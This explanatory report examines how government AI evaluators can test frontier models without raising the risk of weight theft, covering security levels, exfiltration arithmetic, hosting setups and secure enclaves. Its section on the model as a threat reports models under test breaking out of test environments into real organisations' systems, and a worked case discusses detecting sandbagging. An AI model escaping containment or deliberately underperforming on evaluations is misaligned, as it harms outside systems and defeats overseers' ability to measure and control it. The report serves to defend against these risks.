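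Agencies that discovered a breach quickly were sometimes slow to explain it. The OCC requires a bank to report a serious computer incident within 36 hours of identifying it, but the OCC took two weeks to publish its own first notice and another six to acknowledge how sensitive the emails were. It needed time to read the emails, but it could have warned the banks earlier that their documents might be in them. During a two-month delay, an attacker who stole an AI developer's test report might be able to exploit a weakness described in it.

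### Limits of the record

These cases do not show how likely a regulator is to leak. They include only leaks that someone detected and made public, and nobody has counted the agencies that received similar secrets and kept them. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has handled drug makers' manufacturing secrets for decades, but the press does not report on years without a known leak. American cases may also be overrepresented, because federal agencies must tell Congress about major security incidents. The list includes no Chinese case, but that is little evidence of how secure companies' files are there.

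Most of the leaks involved email, documents and web portals, which many people use every day. A government that held a model's weights could keep them on a computer with no internet connection and only a few authorised users, so the risk to the weights would probably be lower than these leaks suggest. The leaks are a better guide to the risk for test reports, security documents and correspondence, which officials need to read and discuss. Even a regulator that never receives weights will have plenty of these.

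### Leaks at AI developers and their contractors

Developers have also lost secrets, so material withheld from a regulator can still be stolen. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. He pasted their contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted them into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

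In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, which learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024, a longer delay than the OCC's. Private companies often have more freedom than public agencies to keep such incidents quiet, so the known cases at developers are probably an even less complete sample than those at regulators.

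Contractors are another weak point. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which prepares training data for several developers, had left confidential project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Developers also publish confidential material by mistake, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it included the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a public software release.

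In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, through a contractor's access. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and said it had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. The report concerned use of the model, not theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the access.

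This evidence does not show that regulators are more careless than AI companies. But sharing material with even a regulator with a good record adds risk, because the material can then leak from the regulator as well as from the developer.

### Whether an evaluator has leaked weights

No leak of model weights from a government evaluator is on public record as of December 2026. This is only weak evidence that evaluators can protect weights, because outside evaluators have rarely held them.

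The closest precedents are the leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND cited. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model appeared online, which Mistral's chief executive attributed to an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights appear to have leaked after the developer gave copies to outsiders. Meta had shared its model with many researchers, whereas a government evaluation would involve far fewer people and could impose much stricter controls. But once an evaluator has a copy, the security of the weights also depends on the evaluator's controls.

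## Working out how much each kind of access adds to the risk of weight theft

Thieves may try to steal a model's weights even if no government tests the model, so an evaluator needs to estimate how much its own access adds to the existing risk. A threat assessment does this for a particular evaluation by identifying who might want the weights, how they could use the evaluation to get them, and which safeguards would stop them.

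### Assessing one evaluation

Suppose the AI Office wants to search an unreleased model for backdoors. Three outside experts will spend six weeks studying its activations through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The asset in this assessment is the weights. The test results need a separate assessment, because they would interest different people and leave by different routes. The likely attackers are a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group that hopes to sell the model, and one of the three experts, who might be bribed or hold a grudge. Each could take several routes:

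| Route | How it could happen here | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A hacker tricks an expert into giving up a password and logs in as them | Physical security keys; logins only from approved computers |
| Insider | An expert uses the interface to extract the weights piece by piece | An interface that accepts only certain requests; a cap on outgoing data |
| Copied file | The developer makes an extra copy of the weights for the test and protects it less well | Running the test on a copy that is already well protected |
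| Access left open | An expert's account still works after the six weeks | Automatic expiry on the last day |

For each route, the assessor asks what an attacker would gain that they could not get without the evaluation. A stolen customer password gives access to the model's answers, while a stolen expert's password also gives access to activations and perhaps a way into the developer's network. An extra copy of the weights adds the most risk, because an attacker could steal it without defeating the protections around the original.

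RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including the use of less secure copies, and warned that strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, good passwords do not prevent theft by an expert who has been bribed.

Security can also fail very quickly when access runs through an outside company. Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Safeguards therefore need to be working before the first expert logs in.

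*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends strict identity checks for privileged users and a fast way to revoke their access. It also suggests requiring every message that leaves the model's server to match an incoming request. A thief with malicious software on the server would then also need an account from which to request the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

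An assessor also needs to know which attackers a site can withstand. RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels (SLs) for this purpose. Each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, logs and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys |
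| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; approval by at least two people for sensitive changes |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware; eight independent layers of defence |

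RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. A later document, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), sets out detailed controls for it.

The levels apply to every copy of the weights, so if a developer at SL4 sends a copy to an agency at SL2, a thief needs only enough skill to defeat SL2. RAND's SL4 benchmark also bars third parties from accessing the weights, so a developer that gave a government a copy would depart from it even if the government's computers were very secure.

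The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also matched attackers to levels based on what each group could do in 2024, which may be out of date. AISI has since watched OpenAI's models break into a hardened simulated network by themselves. A criminal group with a similar model might now manage attacks that RAND expected only from states, so an assessor should treat the levels as optimistic.

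### What developers say they meet in 2026

RAND offered its levels as guidance, without a certificate or an inspection scheme. A developer that cites a level is therefore usually assessing itself.

Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, refers to the RAND security levels but makes no unconditional promise to meet the higher ones. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry and that Anthropic's own protections must now cover insiders. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company now thinks some commitments, including those on RAND levels, make sense only if its competitors match them.

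Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures are substantial, but the company does not say which RAND security level they meet together.

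*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes American developers' security commitments as voluntary and inconsistent. A regulator therefore cannot assume that one developer is as secure as another, and should ask each which attackers its defences are meant to stop and how it has tested those defences.

The developer should ask the government the same questions, since EU law does not specify which attackers the Commission must be able to stop. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, and RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what US rules require for top-secret material. A classified facility may therefore meet part of SL5, but the developer would still need to check the rest.

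### The RUSI matrix

A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, rated the risks of giving outsiders different kinds of access, whereas RAND's levels describe how well a site is protected. The taskforce's paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops and the views of 39 experts from developers, testing organisations, government and civil society.

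They defined seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open too long. Their summary says they set these against six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main means of attack, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

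The ratings most relevant to weights are these:

| Type of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data, or evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
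| The servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as the only kind of access with a high risk of theft. But they consider write access the most dangerous across all the risks, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rate queries and evaluation results as the least risky overall.

The matrix gives theft through queries a medium rating, but its "model theft" category includes distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first one's answers. Distillation can produce a useful imitation but does not copy the weights, so the rating for ordinary queries should probably be lower for weight theft alone. The rating for write access may need to be higher, since evaluators who can change a model's internals can often read them too.

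The ratings are expert judgements of how much a type of access would help an attacker, not of how likely an attack is. The taskforce calls them indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part. Developers have an interest in showing that access is risky, although the paper argues for more outside testing with better safeguards and against blanket restrictions.

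The study also deliberately excludes government regulators and covers only private evaluation companies and independent researchers. Most of the routes to theft still apply to regulators, because a stolen password works the same way whoever owned it. Many of the proposed controls also apply, such as credentials that expire automatically and test environments that block exports.

The taskforce assumes that access rests on a contract or memorandum, which lets a developer insist on a security check first. That fits AISI and CAISI, but the European Commission can demand access by law. A regulator may also hold material from several competing developers, which makes it a more attractive target than a small testing company. An assessor should therefore keep the matrix's routes but assume more capable attackers.

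### Illustration: how long it takes to copy the weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

A thief may not need the weights at full precision. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with four bits per weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief who can retrain the model afterwards could probably compress it to about one bit per weight. The last column of the table uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which caps the data leaving the site in a year at 5% of the size of the weights (here, 50 gigabytes).

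| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 50 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| 1 bit per weight | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 years |

These results depend on the connection speed and the degree of compression. Even a limit of 10 megabits per second might give defenders little more than a day. RAND advises assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, which gives times slightly shorter than those in the bottom row.

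Extra time helps only if someone is watching the connection. The intruder at the US bank regulator reportedly had access to email for about 21 months, long enough to copy this model many times at 10 megabits per second. A very low cap, by contrast, protects the weights even if nobody notices the theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connections. The calculation also assumes that the connection is the only way out, so it doesn't cover a person who leaves with a hard drive.

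RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether these output caps are practical. The caps suit evaluations better than commercial services, because a few testers need far less text than millions of customers. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher can receive a gigabyte of output a month, well over 100 million words. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to extract a terabyte.

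Activations are much bulkier than text. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token it processes. Exporting them all would take 3.2 megabytes per token, so about 310,000 tokens would fill a terabyte. An evaluator who needs that much data cannot work under a tight cap on outbound data, and a thief could hide weights in the traffic. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests processing such data inside the protected area and sending out only the results.

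### Illustration: adding a government copy

Now suppose that the developer's site has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The government holds a second copy, which has an independent 5% chance. The chance that both copies stay safe is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, so the chance that a thief breaches at least one site is 6.9%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)(1 - 0.05) = 0.069$$

The second copy adds 4.9 percentage points, which is almost the whole of the government's own risk.

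Both percentages are invented, and the total depends mostly on the government's 5%. If the government's site were as safe as the developer's, the total would be about 4%. Whether breaches at the two sites are independent matters less. A flaw in shared software could lead to breaches at both, but with these percentages the total would always lie between 5% and 7%.

The calculation also assumes that the government keeps its copy for the whole year. If the risk were spread evenly over the year, deleting the copy after a month would remove most of the added risk and lower the total to about 2.4%.

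Nobody has good figures to put into this formula. The known breaches at agencies do not give a yearly rate, and RAND's scores for different attacks are rough averages of expert ratings on a scale from one to five. An assessor should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. If a government copy looks unacceptable even at a 1% risk, the assessor does not need to settle whether the true figure is 3% or 5%.

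The same method works for API or interface access, which creates no second copy but may raise the developer's own 2% slightly.

### The model under test as a threat

AI models, as well as people, can cause security incidents, and in 2026 several did so during their own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models that were supposed to be in a closed environment reached the open internet and entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic did not find any of the three incidents until July, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed them.

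According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, and for much of the time they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents, but sealing the environment is not always enough. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment the same summer by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

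Government evaluators have had the same problem. In August AISI reported that a model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic, AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

No model stole its own weights in Anthropic's three incidents, and the tests ran on computers with no access to the company's sensitive systems. A government that holds a copy of the weights should likewise store them on one machine and let the model run commands only on another. Otherwise, a mistake in the network settings could expose the weights as well as other people's systems.

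A government evaluator therefore has to contain the model as well as protect it from thieves. The EU's Article 78 does not clearly impose this duty, because its cybersecurity rule protects the information that an authority obtains, and a company whose systems a tested model enters may have no connection to that information. Until the law is clearer, the evaluator should write the duty into its test plan and name the person responsible for each check. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices that would suit a government too:

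- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that gets stuck may look for targets elsewhere.
- State in the instructions which systems the model may and may not touch.
- Monitor the model's actions as they happen, and stop the run if it goes outside those limits.

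In the EU, the Commission can make a developer switch off logs that would reveal the test questions. The developer may then be unable to see that a model has left the test environment, so the Commission's own evaluators would have to monitor for this live.

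## Choosing where the model runs: the developer's site or the government's

An evaluator can reach a model over the internet, work at the developer's premises, run a copy on government computers, or use a third site that both sides supervise. If the developer controls the computers, it has more opportunity to watch or influence the test. Running the model on government computers makes the test more private but creates a second copy of the weights that could be stolen.

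### Four setups compared

| Setup | Who could steal the weights through it | Who can watch or shape the test | Tests it allows | Hardware and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote API access | Hardly anyone, unless the interface exposes internals | The developer | Questions and answers; more with a special interface | Ordinary computers and a small team |
| Officials at the developer's premises | A dishonest visitor, or an employee who helps one | The developer, which owns the room and the machines | Almost any, if the developer cooperates | The developer's hardware; travel and escorts |
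| Copy on government computers | Government staff, contractors and intruders | The government | Any test of the model itself, but not of the developer's live safeguards | Several servers and a permanent security team |
| Jointly supervised site | Staff of either side or of the site's operator | Each side can watch the other | Same as for a government copy | A dedicated site with staff from both sides |

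If a regulator accesses the model remotely, a stolen password exposes the model's answers but not its weights. Remote tests can also examine some of the model's internals if the developer builds an interface to them, an approach that Charnock and colleagues call "structured access".

The main weakness is that the evaluator cannot see which model is answering. The developer could connect the account to a more cautious version than the one it plans to sell, by mistake or on purpose. The evaluator can partly check this by repeating some questions on the released product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest a statistical version of this check, in which auditors record a "signature" of the model they tested and compare it with that of the deployed model.

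A visit to the developer's premises suits tools and documents that the developer will not offer over the internet. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including review rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. They also recommend separating duties; for example, one evaluator could run an analysis while someone else decides which results may leave the building. A single liaison at the company can handle the evaluators' requests, which saves its engineers time.

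These safeguards also let the host observe the test. An escort who can read the evaluator's screen learns the test questions, so the two sides should agree beforehand that the escort will monitor the evaluator without viewing their work.

**A government copy.** Hardware is a large part of the cost. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example, which fills a terabyte, would barely fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (about 1.1 terabytes of memory) and would need a second server for its working memory. Retraining takes much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes, which requires at least 15 such servers. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need far fewer.

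The government would also need software to run the model and people who understand it. Google runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so a copy might not work on Nvidia servers until engineers had adapted it. If they made a mistake, the model could perform worse in tests and look safer than it is. The filters and account checks around a commercial model run on the developer's systems, so testing the weights alone would not show how well those protections work.

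The developer and the government could instead put a copy of the model at a joint site, a neutral data centre where one person from each side must approve every login and every file that leaves. A thief on either side would then need an accomplice on the other or a way around the controls. Brundage and colleagues note that companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, in which a "clean team" examines both firms' secrets in an isolated "clean room". A joint site still adds a second copy, and it is probably the slowest option to arrange, because the parties must agree on who runs it and who pays if something goes wrong. No such site for frontier models is publicly known.

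### How deep the access must go

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can support. They wrote the levels for private auditors who examine a whole company, so a regulator with one narrow question may need less.

| Level | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
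| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, sample logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks on the hardware, inspection of weights and short-notice visits | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

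The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

An evaluator can reach AAL-1 through remote access and a few documents, and AAL-2 by adding a better interface and some visits. AAL-4 calls for the ability to inspect weights, but an auditor could do that at the developer's site. At the two highest levels, the auditor must be able to detect deception by the company, so it needs an independent view of the company's computers as well as its models. A government copy of one model would not provide that view, because it would reveal nothing about other models the developer had trained in secret.

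According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and time. Deeper access is worth less when time is short, because evaluators cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

### What the testing bodies do now

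There is no public evidence that AISI, CAISI or the AI Office holds the unpublished weights of a frontier model. (Any of them can download a model whose developer publishes its weights, such as DeepSeek's.)

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The special access it has described, such as access to models with their safeguards disabled, does not require a copy of the weights. In 2025, AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would hardly have been long enough to install and secure a copy on government computers. It has also taken part in a small trial of encrypted hardware with Anthropic, but the trial did not involve a production model.

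The UK government may want the option of stronger hosting later. Its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, describes a joint research programme between AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The programme covers protecting model weights, but it is not a plan for AISI to collect them.

NIST says CAISI also frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. The government would most plausibly hold its own copy of a model for CAISI's classified tests, but NIST does not say whether the developer or the government runs the computers used in those tests.

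The AI Office has the strongest legal power of the three but little capacity to host models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began in August. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported three days later that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe the same team.

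Whichever figure is right, running a secure data centre would occupy much of the staff. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed around the clock needs about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. Two such posts would need about ten people, more than a quarter of a team of 36. The Commission could borrow guards and engineers from elsewhere or hire contractors, but each would be another person who might gain access to the weights.

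The Office's first formal step was to send developers requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Act requires the Office to request information before it conducts a compliance evaluation, so starting with documents is not in itself a sign of weakness.

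When the Office evaluates a model, it can avoid buying most of the hardware by using the European Commission's power to demand access to the developer's hosting infrastructure. For a small team, this power is probably more useful than the power to request weights.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

Governments have faced the same choice with ordinary software. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff examined the source code and hardware of Huawei equipment used in British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its work programme and sponsored its employees' security clearances. A board oversaw the centre from 2014, with a senior official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

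The centre found and reported serious problems even though Huawei, the company it was examining, was paying for it. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that in 2019 the board could give only "limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei's equipment, though it did not blame the flaws on the Chinese state. The next year's report described a vulnerability "of national significance", which engineers fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

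The centre struggled to prove that it was examining the right product. Programmers write source code, which a build process turns into the file that a machine runs. In 2019 the board could not confirm that the code in Banbury matched the software in British networks. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out that Huawei could in principle have supplied clean code for review while installing something else. The NCSC wanted the centre to be able to build the software itself and show that the result was equivalent to the installed version, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. In 2020, a decade after the centre opened, Huawei supplied code that met this standard for eight product builds.

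An AI evaluator could have the same problem, even with a copy of the weights. The developer might keep training the model after handing over the copy, or add instructions and filters that change how the released model behaves. So the evaluator needs to compare its copy with the deployed model before relying on the results.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes other limits. A contractual dispute restricted the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine hardware items that the centre requested in 2020, although the board concluded that this did not harm the work. American trade sanctions forced Huawei to move the centre into a new subsidiary. They also led the NCSC to advise phone companies to stop buying some Huawei products, partly because it doubted that the centre could still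 provide enough assurance about them.

Auditors from Ernst & Young nevertheless found that the controls protecting the centre's independence worked. The centre produced 30 reports in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

The Banbury centre had 39 staff to examine Huawei's products alone. The AI Office's team is about the same size but covers every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It can hire outside experts, but it cannot examine each company as closely as the centre examined Huawei.

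### Microsoft's source code centres

Microsoft created its Government Security Program to give national governments controlled access to Windows source code (Microsoft, 2003). More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Officials can read, but not change, selected code through a secure web portal. For deeper analysis, they can visit one of four "Transparency Centers", where Microsoft controls the building and the computers.

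The programme shows that a company can let many governments inspect valuable code without giving each a copy to keep. Agencies typically study the code remotely before they visit. An AI evaluator could likewise use remote tests to work out which questions need a visit.

Critics mainly object to how much control Microsoft keeps. FOSS Force, a site about open-source software, objected that officials could inspect only ten products, in an environment that Microsoft completely controlled. However, when the Singapore centre opened, Siew (2016) reported in *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments* that governments could examine the code with their own tools. That makes an inspection more independent, though the host still decides what is on the computer.

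Microsoft and the agencies do not publish regular findings like those of the Huawei board, so outsiders cannot tell how many flaws the visits have uncovered. The centres are therefore better evidence that controlled access is practical than that it uncovers flaws.

### Three worked decisions

If AISI wants to know whether a new chatbot would help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, remote API access is enough, because the answer depends on what the chatbot tells its users. It is also the most realistic setup, because the test then includes the developer's filters.

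The main risk is that AISI's questions end up in a model's training data. To check for this, AISI could divide 200 questions at random into two sets of 100, send one set before release and use the other on the released product. A much better result on the first set might mean that the questions had leaked, or that AISI had tested a different version. With scores near 50%, though, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.

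Remote access would not work if the questions were classified, because AISI could not send them to an ordinary commercial server.

**A test with safeguards removed.** Next, CAISI wants to know whether a criminal who got around the same model's safeguards could use it to break into a hospital's network. The developer can prepare a version without safeguards and keep it on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only the outputs. Remote access is therefore enough here too, with the simulated hospital network running on separate, isolated computers.

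The account now needs much stronger protection, because anyone who steals the password gets a hacking tool without safeguards. If the developer has agreed not to record the questions, it can still watch for misuse by logging the time, origin and size of each request. If the developer considers the version without safeguards too dangerous to offer over the internet, the next option is to let the regulator use it in a room at the developer's premises.

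**A test that needs fine-tuning or activations.** In the third case, the AI Office suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One way to check is to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, here on a few examples of the task done well. If its score rises much more than so few examples could explain, the model probably had the ability already. The Office can do this remotely if the developer provides a fine-tuning interface. The Office uploads the examples, and the altered model stays on the developer's computers, which do the training. Evaluators who want to change the training method itself will probably need a more flexible interface or a visit to the developer's site.

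The other approach is to look for signs of sandbagging in the activations. The evaluators can send a program to the developer's computers that trains a "probe", a simple formula that uses a model's activations to predict whether it is holding back. For the 100-layer model in the earlier example, probes on every layer would together take up no more space than the raw activations for a single token. The evaluators could export only the probes and leave terabytes of activations on the developer's computers.

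If the developer refuses to run outside code over a remote connection, the evaluators can work on its premises, where both sides can inspect the code first. They would need a copy of the model elsewhere only if they had reason to think the developer was interfering with the test. Even then, they should try a joint site before a government one, because the developer could help guard the weights without controlling the computers.

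### Signs of a wrong choice

Warning signs that the host has too much control include the developer insisting on approving each question, choosing which version the evaluators see, or repeatedly delivering access late. Another is a model that behaves noticeably better in the official test than for ordinary customers, although the developer may simply have changed it since the test. The evaluators should first ask for an explanation and repeat the test. If doubts remain, they should move to a setup in which they control more of the computers.

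Other signs mean the government has taken more than it needs. If evaluators got the weights but their test plan consists only of questions and answers, they could have worked remotely. The same is true if the copy sits unused for weeks because nobody at the agency can get it running.

The most serious warning sign is a copy of the model that nobody can account for. Backups count as copies, and so do fine-tuned versions, which contain most of what a thief would want. The evaluators should keep a register of where each copy is, who approved it and when someone deleted it. If the register lists two copies and the storage system holds three, they should stop the test until they know where the third came from and who has had access to it.

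## Testing a model inside encrypted hardware

In the setups described so far, whoever controls the computers could look at what the other side brings to the test. A secure enclave, a processor feature that encrypts data while the processor is using it, could prevent this. The developer loads the model's weights into the enclave, the evaluator loads the test questions, and neither can read the other's material. Google has let outside evaluators test one of its closed models this way. Whether a regulator could rely on the method depends mostly on who houses the machine and what information has to leave it.

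### Why both sides need secrecy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods protect developers much better than evaluators. Most outside tests still run through the developer's API. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that the developer keeps the promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private ones.

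An evaluator may also want to hide its methods, because a developer that knew how its model would be scored could raise the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the US emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and polluted more at other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect the test, because developers usually know when one is taking place.

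Developers want to monitor evaluators to make sure they stay within the agreed limits and protect what they receive, but monitoring can reveal the evaluators' questions. Several technical proposals for private audits, including some that use cryptographic proofs, still let the developer see the whole audit.

A developer can refuse voluntary testing if it dislikes the terms, so its secrets tend to get more protection. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and endanger the model. The European Commission's power to have logging disabled is already a partial step in that direction.

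One objection is that secrecy makes tests worse. After the group now called METR tested an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback but reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access and better information. Their reply is most convincing for a regulator checking compliance, because the regulator must be able to show that the company did not shape the result.

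If both sides could agree on a neutral person to trust with their secrets, that person could also run the test. In an enclave, a computer does much of that person's job.

### How an enclave works

In an enclave, a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

The protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, a valid signature no longer proves that.

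When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key for that enclave and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud employee who inspected the memory should see only scrambled data.

Encryption would not help the evaluator if the program inside the enclave sent the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to know what software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip then signs a report of these measurements, called an attestation. Each side compares the measurements with the ones it expects and sends its data only if they all match. Each side also supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can reuse an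 old report.

A hash identifies a program but does not show what it does. To establish that, the two sides need a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and the same hash. If someone has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose the mismatch by rebuilding from the source. The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment struggled for years with a similar problem.

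The software must also leave out many ordinary features. An enclave's operating system has remote login, keyboard and screen disabled so that nobody can tamper with the program. Trask and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in remotely after the attestation and changes it. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed-source, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

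Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has built similar protection into its GPUs since the H100 generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out that parts of NVIDIA's system are proprietary or undocumented, which makes its security claims harder for outsiders to verify.

### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues do this with PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, in seven steps:

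1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code that runs the test.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange a fake model and fake questions to practise on. This step is optional.
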